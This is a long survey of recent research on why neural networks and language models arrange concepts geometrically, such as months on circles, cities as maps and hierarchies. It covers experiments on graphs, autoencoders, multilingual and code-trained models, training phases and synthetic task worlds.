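In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) more directly challenge the idea that variety causes these shapes. They trained networks to memorize graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In each training example, the network received one point and had to predict a point linked to it. The researchers assigned the links arbitrarily, so no rule could predict one link from the others, and no link appeared in a variety of contexts.

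A network can store a graph as a lookup table, giving each point an arbitrary vector and recording the links in a later layer. It can also arrange the vectors so that their positions reflect distances along the graph. Both methods can fit the training data.

One of the graphs had many separate paths leading out from a central point. After training only on individual links, the network gave the two ends of each path more similar vectors than the ends of different paths, although the two ends of a path had never appeared together. The layout was also useful. In a related experiment, the researchers also trained the network on 75 per cent of the paths to name the first point on the path to a given endpoint. It could then do this for paths left out of this training, with up to 100 per cent accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 points.

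Noroozizadeh and colleagues then tested the usual explanations:

- **The task demands it.** The layout appeared even when the task involved only neighbouring points.
- **The network has no room for a lookup table.** When the researchers froze the starting vectors, the same small networks could still memorize the links by lookup. The layout also appeared without weight decay.
- **The layout is easier to find.** On a tiny graph, training could find a lookup table in two steps, while the layout took about 100.
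- **The layout takes less storage.** For simple graphs such as rings, the lookup table was at most twice as complex, whether measured in bits or by the size of the weights.

The last two results are a problem for the storage argument. Unlike in modular addition, the lookup table and the orderly layout need similar amounts of storage here, but the networks still move from the first to the second.

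The researchers have a partial explanation based on the same mathematics as the circle of months. They studied a simpler network that consists only of vectors, each used for both input and output. Trained with the usual penalty, −ln p, it kept the graph's largest patterns and lost most of the others, even when its vectors had more numbers than the graph had points. On a ring, the table of neighbours has the same symmetry as the table of months, so the largest patterns are again sine and cosine waves, and the network learned a circle. These patterns also contain information about points many links apart. But this simple network can't build an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't explain why deeper networks learn the layout when they could learn a lookup table instead.

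These results show that varied contexts aren't necessary for a geometric layout, but they don't rule out other roles for variety. The training data covered every link in the graph, and most points belonged to more than one link, so the separate facts fitted together into a larger structure. Natural text, by contrast, is incomplete and noisy, so varied contexts may help a model recover relations that it can't learn directly.

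### When limited space produces the shape

Limited space does seem to matter in some networks. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress their input into fewer numbers and then approximately reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage.

With fewer numbers than words, the words' vectors have to overlap. Let fᵢ be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't. The network reconstructs it as

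f̂ᵢ = max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the word's vector, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum covers the other words. Researchers had usually treated this sum as interference that the network needed to suppress. But if two words often appear together, overlapping vectors can help. When "December" is present, it adds to the evidence for "Christmas". For words related to the Beatles, the context was often essential. The network reconstructed them poorly on their own, but in 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction.

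The months formed a circle in a network that compressed the 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers. As the researchers gave the compressed vectors more dimensions, the months moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle faded. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered layout at higher dimensions than the months did, so the number of dimensions at which a shape disappears depends on the words.

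Weight decay also favoured layouts based on shared patterns. In the simplest analysis, giving every word its own strong direction requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, one per word, while keeping only the main patterns requires 1,000, one per number in the compressed vector. In networks with 800-number vectors, weight decay restored groups of related words that had become less distinct.

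This suggests that a more varied corpus may also affect geometry by adding words and concepts that have to share the same number of dimensions, which would make overlap more useful. This is my inference, because Prieto and colleagues changed the length of the vectors, not the variety of the text.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who found shapes even with plenty of space and no weight decay. The difference may come from the training penalty. The autoencoders minimized squared error, while the graph networks used −ln p, the penalty that language models use. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think their penalty itself favours the largest patterns, but neither group compared the two penalties on the same deep network.

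Prieto and colleagues also distinguish between shapes that come from correlations between words and shapes that a network needs for a calculation. They trained a small network on questions such as whether one US city was north-west of another. They used the 1,000 largest cities and showed each pair only once, so no two cities tended to appear together. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities still predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the internal directions that encoded the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing those directions reduced it to 22 per cent.

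The circle in modular addition also comes from a calculation. In a language model, word statistics and calculation could both contribute to the same shape. The statistics might arrange the months in a circle, which the model could then use to work out which month comes five months after November.

### Hierarchies and changing meanings

In February 2026, Karkada and colleagues listed hierarchies among the structures their theory didn't explain. Three months later, Nava and Wyart (2026) gave a similar explanation for hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, so that "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". They found that the co-occurrence of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them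 in this tree.

They proved that the main patterns in such a table follow the branches. The largest pattern gives all the words the same sign. The next gives plants and animals opposite signs, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Broader splits have more variance because more words contribute to them. With the rate of decline they measured for organisms, the split between plants and animals has about 1.5 times the variance of the split between birds and fish. They found the predicted order in word2vec vectors for many small hierarchies of words, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its output tokens.

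This work largely avoids words with several meanings. Nava and Wyart selected words whose place in the tree was unambiguous, and Karkada and colleagues left out "May" when calculating the main directions of the circle of months. Because "May" has other meanings, its word2vec vector lies away from that circle. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own stays out of place through all the layers, but after the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place on the circle as it passes through the model.

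A table with one row per word can't describe this movement. Pair counts can also miss structure that depends on three or more tokens. In the RRXOR process, for instance, any two bits are statistically independent, so pair counts show no structure, but Shai and colleagues' transformer still learned an orderly layout for it.

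## 2025 to 2026: Language models trained on different mixes of text

The word-count theory implies that a model's geometry should change when the statistics of its training text change. Researchers have compared models across languages, between English and computer code, at different stages of training and under different training settings. These models are closer to the ones people use than the networks in most of the earlier experiments. But nearly all the comparisons change something else along with the variety of the text, most often the amount of text.

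### Two languages with one hidden grammar

Multilingual models give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, especially in their middle layers. In October 2026, *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues) offered an explanation based on a grammar with several levels.

The researchers invented pairs of languages in which every sentence starts as one abstract symbol. Rules replace each symbol with two others, so after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. Each symbol has four possible rules. The two languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different symbols and rules lower down, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar. To produce a sentence and its translation, the researchers generate the upper part once and finish it separately in each language.

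The best way to predict the next token is to work up from the tokens to the hidden symbols, then back down to the next token. A network that does this one step per layer infers the shared symbols in its middle layers, so the vectors for translations should be most alike there. Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages followed this pattern. Doshi and colleagues measured the similarity using information imbalance, which is based on how high each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set of vectors ranks by closeness in the other. The score is near 0 when the neighbours agree and near 1 when the two sets are unrelated.

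The amount of data matters because networks learn such a grammar from the bottom up. Within one language, a symbol one level above the tokens can produce 4 strings, one two levels up 64, and one three levels up 16,384, so higher symbols are much harder to recognise from their strings. A network trained on few sentences learns only the lowest rules, which the languages don't share, and its vectors for a sentence and its translation have little in common. With more sentences, it also learns the higher rules, which the languages do share, and the vectors become more alike.

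More data here means more distinct sentences, since the networks went through each set repeatedly until they stopped improving. The experiment is therefore similar to adding levels to CoinRun, although the larger sets may also have led to longer training.

Doshi and colleagues also held the total number of sentences fixed and changed the share from each language. Similarity rose steadily as the rarer language's share grew. In this theory, a balanced mix helps because the rarer language gets enough data for the network to reach the shared rules, not because the mix is more varied. In earlier measurements on a real multilingual model, the similarity between English and another language also rose with that language's presence online, though less steeply. Doubling the share lowered the imbalance by roughly 29 per cent in the artificial languages, compared with roughly 13 per cent for doubling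 the online presence in the real model.

Another of their experiments more cleanly isolates one kind of variety, the mixing of two languages within sentences. Two languages can have layouts of the same shape that point in different directions, so that a probe fitted on one language fails on the other. The researchers replaced each lower branch of a sentence with its translation with probability ε. Without mixing, a probe for the shared symbols didn't transfer well between languages, however many sentences the network had seen. With the number of sentences fixed, more mixing improved transfer. The number of sentences needed for transfer was proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubled it. Mixing puts phrases from one language into the contexts of the other, and it gave the two layouts common directions. The layouts had similar shapes even without mixing, including when separate networks were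 each trained on one language.

### Real languages, with equal and unequal data

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a similar result in natural text. They used the Goldfish models, small language models each trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. They ran translated sentences through models of nine languages and used CKA to compare the vectors. For the largest training sets, the average score in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the translations no longer matched.

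The score rose with every increase in training data. This is mostly evidence about the effect of quantity, but larger collections also cover more subjects, and the models trained on the two larger amounts of data had about three times as many parameters as the others. Mixing languages can't have caused the rise, because the non-English training sets contained at most 0.1 per cent English.

As in the artificial languages, the layouts had similar shapes but pointed in different directions. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit a single rotation from the English model's vectors to the German model's. They then rotated the English model's vector for one country and inserted it into the German model in place of that model's vector for another country. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for random vectors.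 Inserting the German model's own vector for the first country had the same effect in 98 per cent of cases.

They also paired the English model with models of Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, languages with relatively little text online. When these models had as much training data as the English one, the matched scores exceeded the shuffled ones by 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. A model can develop a similar layout even for a language with little text online, provided it gets enough text in that language.

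Commercial and open multilingual models are trained on more text in some languages than in others. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (August 2026), Meyer and Buys measured the vectors for tokens in 30 languages in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They calculated the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens, which is high when the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, and isotropy, which is how evenly the vectors spread over all available dimensions. The table shows how each measure in the final layer correlates, by rank, with the amount of text available in a language.

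| Models | Correlation with crowding | Correlation with even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | −0.88 to −0.95 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.58 to −0.74 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.25 to −0.42 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

Languages with less text had more crowded vectors in every model, but the relationship was much weaker in Gemma, which covers more languages well. Amharic didn't fit the pattern. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script, since all the other languages in the study use the Latin alphabet.

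The developers don't publish how much text they used in each language, so Meyer and Buys estimated it from a public web collection. A language with little text online probably also has text on fewer subjects, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the range of subjects. Meyer and Buys report a strong and consistent relationship between the amount of data and geometry, but they don't claim that the amount is the main cause.

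They also tested whether crowding harms the models by training each one further on ten African languages, with and without a penalty on crowded vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty lowered the average cosine similarity by 0.69, but the average test score was 25.3 per cent with the penalty and 25.2 without it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, further training without the penalty raised the score from 23.1 to 25.0 per cent, while cosine similarity fell by only 0.02. The penalty brought slightly larger gains in a few other cases, but overall, crowding looks more like a by-product of scarce data than the reason these models do badly.

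### English and code

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, November 2026) compared kinds of text that differ much more from one another. Parra trained 25 copies of a small GPT-2 model, five on each of five collections. The collections were TinyStories, a set of simple English stories; Python programs; functions in the language C; the same C functions translated into assembly language; and the same functions translated into machine code. All the models then read the same 243 English sentences.

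The table shows the CKA similarity between models trained on the same collection, measured in the upper two-thirds of their layers.

| Training text | Passes through the text | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Python | 6.8 | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0 | 0.67 |

Models that agreed closely didn't always have rich layouts. The participation ratio, which estimates the number of effective dimensions, grew to about 26 in the English models. The machine-code models agreed almost as closely but used only two or three effective dimensions. Untrained models had the highest ratios, 83 in the first layer and 62 in the last, so a high ratio alone doesn't show that a model has learned a rich layout.

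Parra also used the models' vectors to predict the brain activity of people reading the same sentences. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.122 for the English models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for the untrained ones. The English models also did better than the code models on a second set of brain recordings, but not on two others.

He cautions against attributing the differences in geometry to the programming languages, because every model was tested on English. The machine-code collection contained only 1 per cent of the words in the test sentences, so training on it would have done little to make a model distinguish them. Such a model might use many more dimensions when reading machine code. The amount of repetition also differed among the code models. The Python models went through their text almost seven times, and 64 per cent of the Python files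 were exact duplicates, while the assembly models saw about a third of their text once.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of varied training data. TinyStories is narrow by most standards, with a small vocabulary and similar plots, yet training on it produced the most consistent layout. A simpler explanation is that the training text matched the test sentences.

Parra also replaced each content word in the English stories with its own invented word, used throughout. The correlation with brain activity stayed about the same (0.115, against 0.107 for the original stories). The word-count theory predicts this, because the replacement leaves co-occurrence unchanged. But randomly swapping content words of the same part of speech, which disrupts co-occurrence, lowered the correlation only to about 0.100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation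 with brain activity therefore seems a poor guide to whether a model's internal representations place months on a circle or cities on a map.

The variety of the test text can also distort a comparison. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) examines intrinsic dimension, an estimate of the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. In a sample of 10,000 words from natural text, there are more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions and similar words. The two groups differ in intrinsic dimension, but the difference reverses when both contain the same number of different words. If each model were tested on its own training text, researchers could easily mistake the variety of the test words for an effect of training.

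### How often a fact appears

The main rival to the diversity hypothesis is that a model develops an orderly representation once it has seen something often enough. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. A relation is linear in their sense if one matrix W and one vector b approximately turn the model's vector s for any subject into its final vector o for the right object:

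o ≈ Ws + b.

They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the result, they used W to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, the edit might make a model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

Across relations, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Success rates were consistently above 90 per cent once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It didn't seem to matter when in training the pairs reached this threshold. Some common relations were already linear after 41 billion of OLMo's 2 trillion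 training tokens.

Frequency is not the only factor. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when its prompt included a few examples. Only 44 per cent of the edits worked, which suggests that a model can answer correctly without representing the relation linearly.

Quantity could explain these results, but they don't rule out variety. Two names that appear together thousands of times on the web usually do so in many different sentences, and Merullo and colleagues counted how often the names appeared together, not how many different contexts they appeared in. Allen-Zhu and Li found that variety mattered far more than repetition in their experiment with invented biographies, but they measured answers to questions rather than linear relations, so the two findings don't directly conflict.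 A good test would compare models trained on a pair of names in one sentence repeated 1,000 times with models trained on the same pair in 1,000 different sentences.

The findings also seem to conflict with Korchinski and colleagues' analysis of word vectors, in which the relation between "king" and "queen" barely depended on how often the two appeared together. This is possibly because pairs that often appear together also share many of the other words they appear with, which would provide the indirect evidence that the word-count theory relies on. Merullo and colleagues compared relations as they occur in existing corpora, without removing any pairs, so they can't distinguish direct from indirect evidence.

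Linearity of this kind doesn't require the representations to form any particular shape either, because the equation could turn a scrambled layout of countries into an equally scrambled layout of cities and every edit would still work.

### Three phases of training

Geometry also changes as a model reads more of the same mix of text. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo and Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. At successive points in training, they passed the same kind of web text through each model and calculated the effective rank of its final vectors. While the prediction penalty fell fairly steadily, the effective rank went through three phases:

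- **Warmup.** The vectors quickly collapse onto a few directions, and the model produces repetitive text that takes little account of the prompt.
- **Expansion.** The effective rank grows by a factor of two or three. The model's probabilities increasingly match how often short sequences of words occur in the training data.
- **Compression.** The variance concentrates along the main directions again. The match with short sequences levels off or declines slightly, while answers to factual questions get much better.

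When a small transformer learned modular addition, its effective rank also rose while it memorised its examples, then fell as it began to generalise. The resemblance is suggestive, but a language model learns many things at different times, and the representations of the largest OLMo model studied expanded and compressed again later.

All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a change in the mix can't explain the phases. The range of text a model has been trained on only grows, while the effective rank falls, rises and falls again. We therefore can't infer how varied the training data was from the effective rank at the end of training. In small simplified models, Li and colleagues reproduced the phases when some tokens were far more common than others and the vectors had far fewer numbers than the vocabulary had tokens. A corpus with a different balance of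 common and rare words might alter the phases, but the researchers didn't train language models on such a corpus.

They also found a reason to be careful with plots of the top principal components. The larger OLMo model answered 97.0 per cent of a set of science questions correctly. It still answered 96.6 per cent correctly after they removed the ten directions with the most variance from its final vectors, but only 15.5 per cent when they kept just those ten. A clear circle in the top two components may reflect something the model has learned, but the model could be relying mostly on directions that the plot leaves out.

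### Different geometry from the same text

In February 2026, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues showed in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* how much geometry can vary when the source of the text stays the same. They trained 108 small OLMo-type models on the Pile, a large public mix of books, websites, code and scientific papers. The models had between 4 and 75 million parameters, not counting token vectors, and differed in training settings and number of training tokens.

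The researchers mainly studied the output layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They calculated its effective rank as a percentage of the maximum, using a slightly different formula from the usual one. Better models tended to have a higher effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same prediction penalty, the effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. Among the smallest models, it ranged from about 10 to 80 per cent.

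Training settings explained much of this. Processing more text in each training step raised the effective rank, especially in the smaller models, though too much text per step made predictions worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, but it helped some models and hurt others. Kulkarni and colleagues think that when each step uses little text, common tokens dominate each adjustment and push many of the output vectors in similar directions.

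Models trained on more tokens had a higher effective rank and made better predictions. But to keep the number of training steps the same, the researchers gave these models more text per step, which raises the effective rank by itself. The higher rank therefore cannot be attributed to the total amount of text alone.

The evidence is less damaging for studies of internal representations. The effective rank of the models' final-layer vectors for text varied much less than that of the output layer, and the two had little relation to each other. Li and colleagues also found their phases by tracking the same model over time, which avoids differences between training set-ups. The evidence matters most for comparisons between model families, because a difference in effective rank between Llama's vectors and Pythia's could come from the training settings rather than the text. The 108 models can't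 be used to test the diversity hypothesis itself, because they were all trained on the same mix.

### The same amount of text, but more varied

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have held the amount of natural text fixed, changed only its variety, and measured the shape of the resulting representations. Several studies changed the variety of a fixed amount of text, but they measured how well the models performed. They also did not fully isolate variety, because choosing different sentences changes what the text is about.

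In the closest study, *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) trained French models to fill in missing words. They started every training set with the same 105 million words of Wikipedia and other text. To this they added either random sentences or sentences chosen to make the vocabulary more varied, as measured by the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the frequency of word i. In the smallest pair of sets, choosing sentences this way raised the entropy from 7.61 to 8.21. Each model had the same computing time.

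The researchers froze the models and trained only a small network on top of them to see what the models had already learned. The table gives scores on two tasks that involve labelling words in people's requests.

| Words in the training set | First task, random text | First task, varied text | Second task, random text | Second task, varied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 million | 51.9 | 61.5 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
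| 230 to 240 million | 59.7 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| About 400 million | 60.3 | 59.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

Variety helped a lot when there was little text, but the advantage had disappeared by 400 million words. This is partly because the sampling method was less selective when it had to choose more sentences. These results come from the two tasks out of six on which varied text made a marked difference, and the researchers trained only one model on each set. When they let the whole model adapt to the tasks, neither kind of text had a consistent advantage.

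The results suggest that varied text made some information easier to read from the frozen models. They don't show whether the models arranged related words in a more orderly way. Estève and colleagues note that text with a more varied vocabulary may also have more varied grammar and subject matter.

*Beyond Scale* (2023) compares models trained on patents, on biomedical text and on a mixture of the two, with the number of tokens fixed, and reports that more varied data led to better predictions. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens of German to compare a single pass through broad web text with about 3.6 passes through a smaller educational collection. The smaller collection is less varied, but the researchers also selected it for quality, so the two datasets differ in both variety and quality.

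Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, worked on a much smaller scale. They trained models on 100,000 words of transcribed speech recorded around 1, 3, 10 or 18 young children. Going from one child to 18 improved predictions of new speech from the whole group by about 0.36 bits per word but had no clear effect on grammar test scores.

Much of the improvement may have come from training text that more closely matched the test text. The test used new speech from all the children, so a mixture of speech from around several children resembled it more closely than the speech around any one child did. The difference in word frequencies between the training and test text accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 67 per cent for the number of children.

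In the same study, Feng and Frank measured an aspect of geometry by comparing the angles between a model's word vectors with people's judgements of how similar the words are. Models trained on artificial dialogue often did better on this measure than models trained on the children's recordings, even with the same number of words. But Feng and Frank didn't apply it to the models trained on speech from different numbers of children.

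## 2025 to 2026: Experiments that change the tasks or impose the shape

An invented world gives researchers more control over variety than natural text does. They can train a network on one kind of question about the world or several, and see how its internal layout changes. In other experiments, researchers remove a shape, shift a model's representations along it or impose it during training, then measure how the model's answers change. These experiments can show that a shape is useful, but its usefulness doesn't explain what produced it.

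### Cities known only by a code

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park placed 5,075 real cities on a flat map by longitude and latitude and gave each one a random code unrelated to its position. The network read training lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" one character at a time and never received the cities' coordinates.

Park wrote seven tasks about this map and trained a separate six-layer transformer on each. The table describes how the city vectors looked when he plotted them.

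| Task | Question | Layout after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? | A diffuse cloud |
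| Perimeter | How long is the boundary around a group of cities? | A sheet |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | None (the network failed to learn the task) |

Despite these differences, a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² close to 1 from every network except the one trained on crossing. The layouts formed early and barely changed after about the first 15 per cent of training, while the networks' answers kept improving.

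The argument that tasks narrow down the possible representations explains only some of this. Triangle areas alone can't fix the proportions of a map, because making it twice as wide and half as tall leaves every area the same. Enough distances do determine the whole map, apart from turning it, shifting it or flipping it over. If that were enough to produce a map-like layout, the distance networks should have had one, but their layouts were the least like those of the other networks.

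### Two tasks, three tasks, seven tasks

Park then trained networks on all 21 pairs of tasks and all 35 groups of three, and used CKA to compare networks that had no task in common. For example, a network trained on distances and angles could be compared with one trained on compass directions and perimeters. Scores fell as low as 0.48 between networks trained on single tasks. With two tasks each, every score was above 0.84 in the fifth layer. The average was about 0.85 in the last three layers, and adding a third task didn't raise it further.

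Training on two tasks also made the result more repeatable. Networks trained on the same pair of tasks from different random starting points scored at least 0.89 against each other.

Neither too few inputs nor shared city codes seems likely to explain these scores. The comparison used about 4,500 cities and only 256 numbers per city. All the networks used the same city codes, which could make their vectors alike for reasons unrelated to geography, but the network that failed to learn crossing used those codes too, and its scores were close to zero.

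Representations that score 0.85 can still have real differences in shape. The flat square and the tetrahedron of four towns scored 0.82, although only the square shows which towns are neighbours. The network trained on all seven tasks provides more direct evidence of a map. Park plotted its top principal components without using the true coordinates, and judged by eye that the cities formed a recognizable map of the world, nearly as clear as the one a probe could extract.

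In this world, training on more varied tasks changed the layout of the model's representations much more than the information in them. A single task was usually enough to make the coordinates readable, and further tasks moved them into the directions with the most variance. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can contain information without that information having a simple shape.

Park regards this as partial support for the multitask scaling hypothesis, but leaves open why training on more tasks makes the coordinates more apparent in the representation. One possible explanation is the mechanism Johnston and Fusi proposed for yes-or-no questions, in which training strengthens whatever part of the representation many answers depend on. A network that only calculates distances can represent the cities in whatever form suits that calculation. If it must also calculate angles and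 areas, the coordinates are the part that all the calculations share. Nobody has tested this explanation on the city networks.

### How much of the data stayed the same

Every network processed 42 million examples. Park generated a million for each task and repeated them as needed, so networks trained on more tasks had more unique examples.

| Tasks | Different examples | Passes through them | Examples of each task, counting repeats |
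|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 42 | 42 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 21 | 21 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 14 | 14 million |
| 7 | 7 million | 6 | 6 million |

Training on two tasks gave a network twice as many different facts about the map as training on one. The experiment didn't include a network trained on two million different distances, or seven million, so it can't completely rule out that the extra facts, rather than the extra kinds of question, produced the more regular layout.

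The extra facts probably aren't the main reason. A million distances include about 390 for each city, far more than are needed to fix its position. Apart from the one trained on crossing, the single-task networks also reached high accuracy, so unfinished learning doesn't explain their odd layouts. As the number of examples rose from one million to three million, most of the change in CKA came in the step that introduced another task. The same pattern would appear if the scores were levelling off, so a direct control would still be useful.

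### A new continent that stays off the map

The shared map was less useful for learning about new places than it had seemed. Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task, each involving at least one of the new cities. He mixed in some of the original data to prevent forgetting. If the network used a single map of all cities for every task, learning where Atlantis was through one task should have let it do the other six for the new cities as well.

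To compare tasks with different units, he scored the improvement in numerical answers as

ln(b/e) / ln(b/s),

where b is the error on the new cities before the additional training, e is the error afterwards, and s is the error on ordinary cities. For example, if the error starts at 1,000 and ordinary cities have an error of 10, reducing it to 100 scores 0.5.

The network improved considerably on all the tasks after it learned about Atlantis through angles. When it learned about Atlantis through distances instead, it could use the new cities only for distances.

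Adding a second task didn't always repair this. Park expected a network trained on two tasks to do as well on each kind of question as the better of the two networks trained on only one of those tasks. Networks trained on pairs that included distance often did worse, so the distance examples were interfering with learning from the other task. In these networks, a probe fitted on 4,000 ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis badly, with errors nearly ten times those for pairs without distance.

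When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, the network placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location wasn't the problem. Limited capacity doesn't seem to be the reason either, because a network with about four times as many parameters still had trouble with distance.

Park calls distance a "divergent" task because its layout differs from the others' when a network learns it alone. More generally, learning about Atlantis through one task carried over better to another when the two tasks' layouts, each learned alone, were more alike. This is surprising because the network being updated had learned all seven tasks together and appeared to have a single map. Park suggests that training on distances changes parts of the representation that neither PCA nor the probe reveals. The evidence is a correlation, and he doesn't claim that making a task's layout more typical would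 fix the problem.

This is close to the fault that the fractured-representation hypothesis predicts. After varied training, the network had an orderly map of the cities it already knew, but no reliable way to add a new one.

### Integers and permutations

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on more tasks also makes a network represent properties that none of those tasks involves. They built one world from integers and another from permutations, which are lists of the numbers 1 to n in some order. The integer tasks include addition, finding a remainder and reversing the digits. The permutation tasks involve computing properties such as the number of descents, which are places where a number is followed by a smaller one. For example, the list 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents.

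The experiment used small four-layer transformers trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks and then frozen. Linear probes were fitted to predict properties from tasks outside the training set. The table gives the probes' average R² in the final layer and the approximate number of examples of each task that a network processed.

| Training tasks | Examples per task | Unseen integer properties | Unseen permutation properties |
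|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 0.215 |
| 1 | 1,280,000 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 640,000 | | 0.259 |
| 4 | 320,000 | | 0.272 |
| 8 | 160,000 | | 0.308 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 0.371 | 0.301 |

For integers, the score rose steadily with the number of tasks. The gain for permutations was smaller. A probe on an untrained network with random weights already explained 21.5 per cent of the variance, because the input contains the whole permutation and some of that information survives even without training. Training on one property didn't improve on this, and training on 16 added less than nine percentage points.

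A simpler network with a single block and no attention showed no such trend on integers. Meng and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the way a transformer handles separate tokens may make it easier to build a representation that suits many tasks.

The second column of the table shows the main difficulty in interpreting these results. Every network trained for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, so networks with more tasks had less practice on each. The integer transformer got 86 per cent of additions right with eight tasks, but only 35 per cent with 16. The researchers fixed the total because they thought a difference in overall training would be a worse confound.

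The scores rose even though the networks knew each task less well, but this does not show that variety has a strong effect. Less practice on each task might itself have helped. Long training on one question can strip a representation of everything irrelevant to the answer, as happened in Johnston and Fusi's single-question networks, so a network that has practised a task less may have discarded less. Insufficient practice could also explain why the permutation score stopped rising after eight tasks. Training single-task networks for 80,000 examples would help to separate the effects of variety and practice.

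Meng and colleagues did control for practice, but in a different test, which measured how well the integer networks learned to subtract 1 from a number after seeing only 20 examples.

| Original training | Accuracy at subtracting 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including adding 1 | 72% |
| The same tasks without adding 1 | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including adding 1 | 21% |
| The same 16 tasks, with twice the training | 36% |

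Including a closely related task in the mix mattered more than including many tasks. Doubling the training, so that each of the 16 tasks got as much practice as in the eight-task mix, recovered only part of the difference. Training on eight tasks also helped very little with other new problems. Accuracy after 20 examples was 8 per cent for modular addition, below 1 per cent for the least common multiple, and zero for sorting.

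### Why the permutations don't converge like the cities

Meng and colleagues also compared networks trained on different permutation properties. Some properties are versions of each other. For example, the number of "recoils" in a permutation is the number of descents in its inverse, the permutation that undoes it. Pairs of networks trained on related properties had an average CKA of 0.14, compared with 0.09 for other pairs.

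The scores rose when the researchers accounted for the relationship by giving one network a permutation and the other its inverse. With the correct transformation for each, scores rose for all eight relationships they tested. Two networks can evidently arrange the same information similarly but in response to different inputs, and an ordinary comparison would miss the similarity.

Even with four tasks each, networks with no task in common averaged only 0.27 to 0.36, and including more related properties didn't raise the score consistently. Park's networks reached 0.85 with two tasks. The two studies measured different things, since a city has one position while a permutation is a list of up to 30 numbers, and the permutation networks had much less training. But the difference in scores fits the idea that tasks have to depend on the same few attributes. Every city task depends on the same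 two coordinates, whereas counting a permutation's descents and finding its longest cycle require quite different facts about it.

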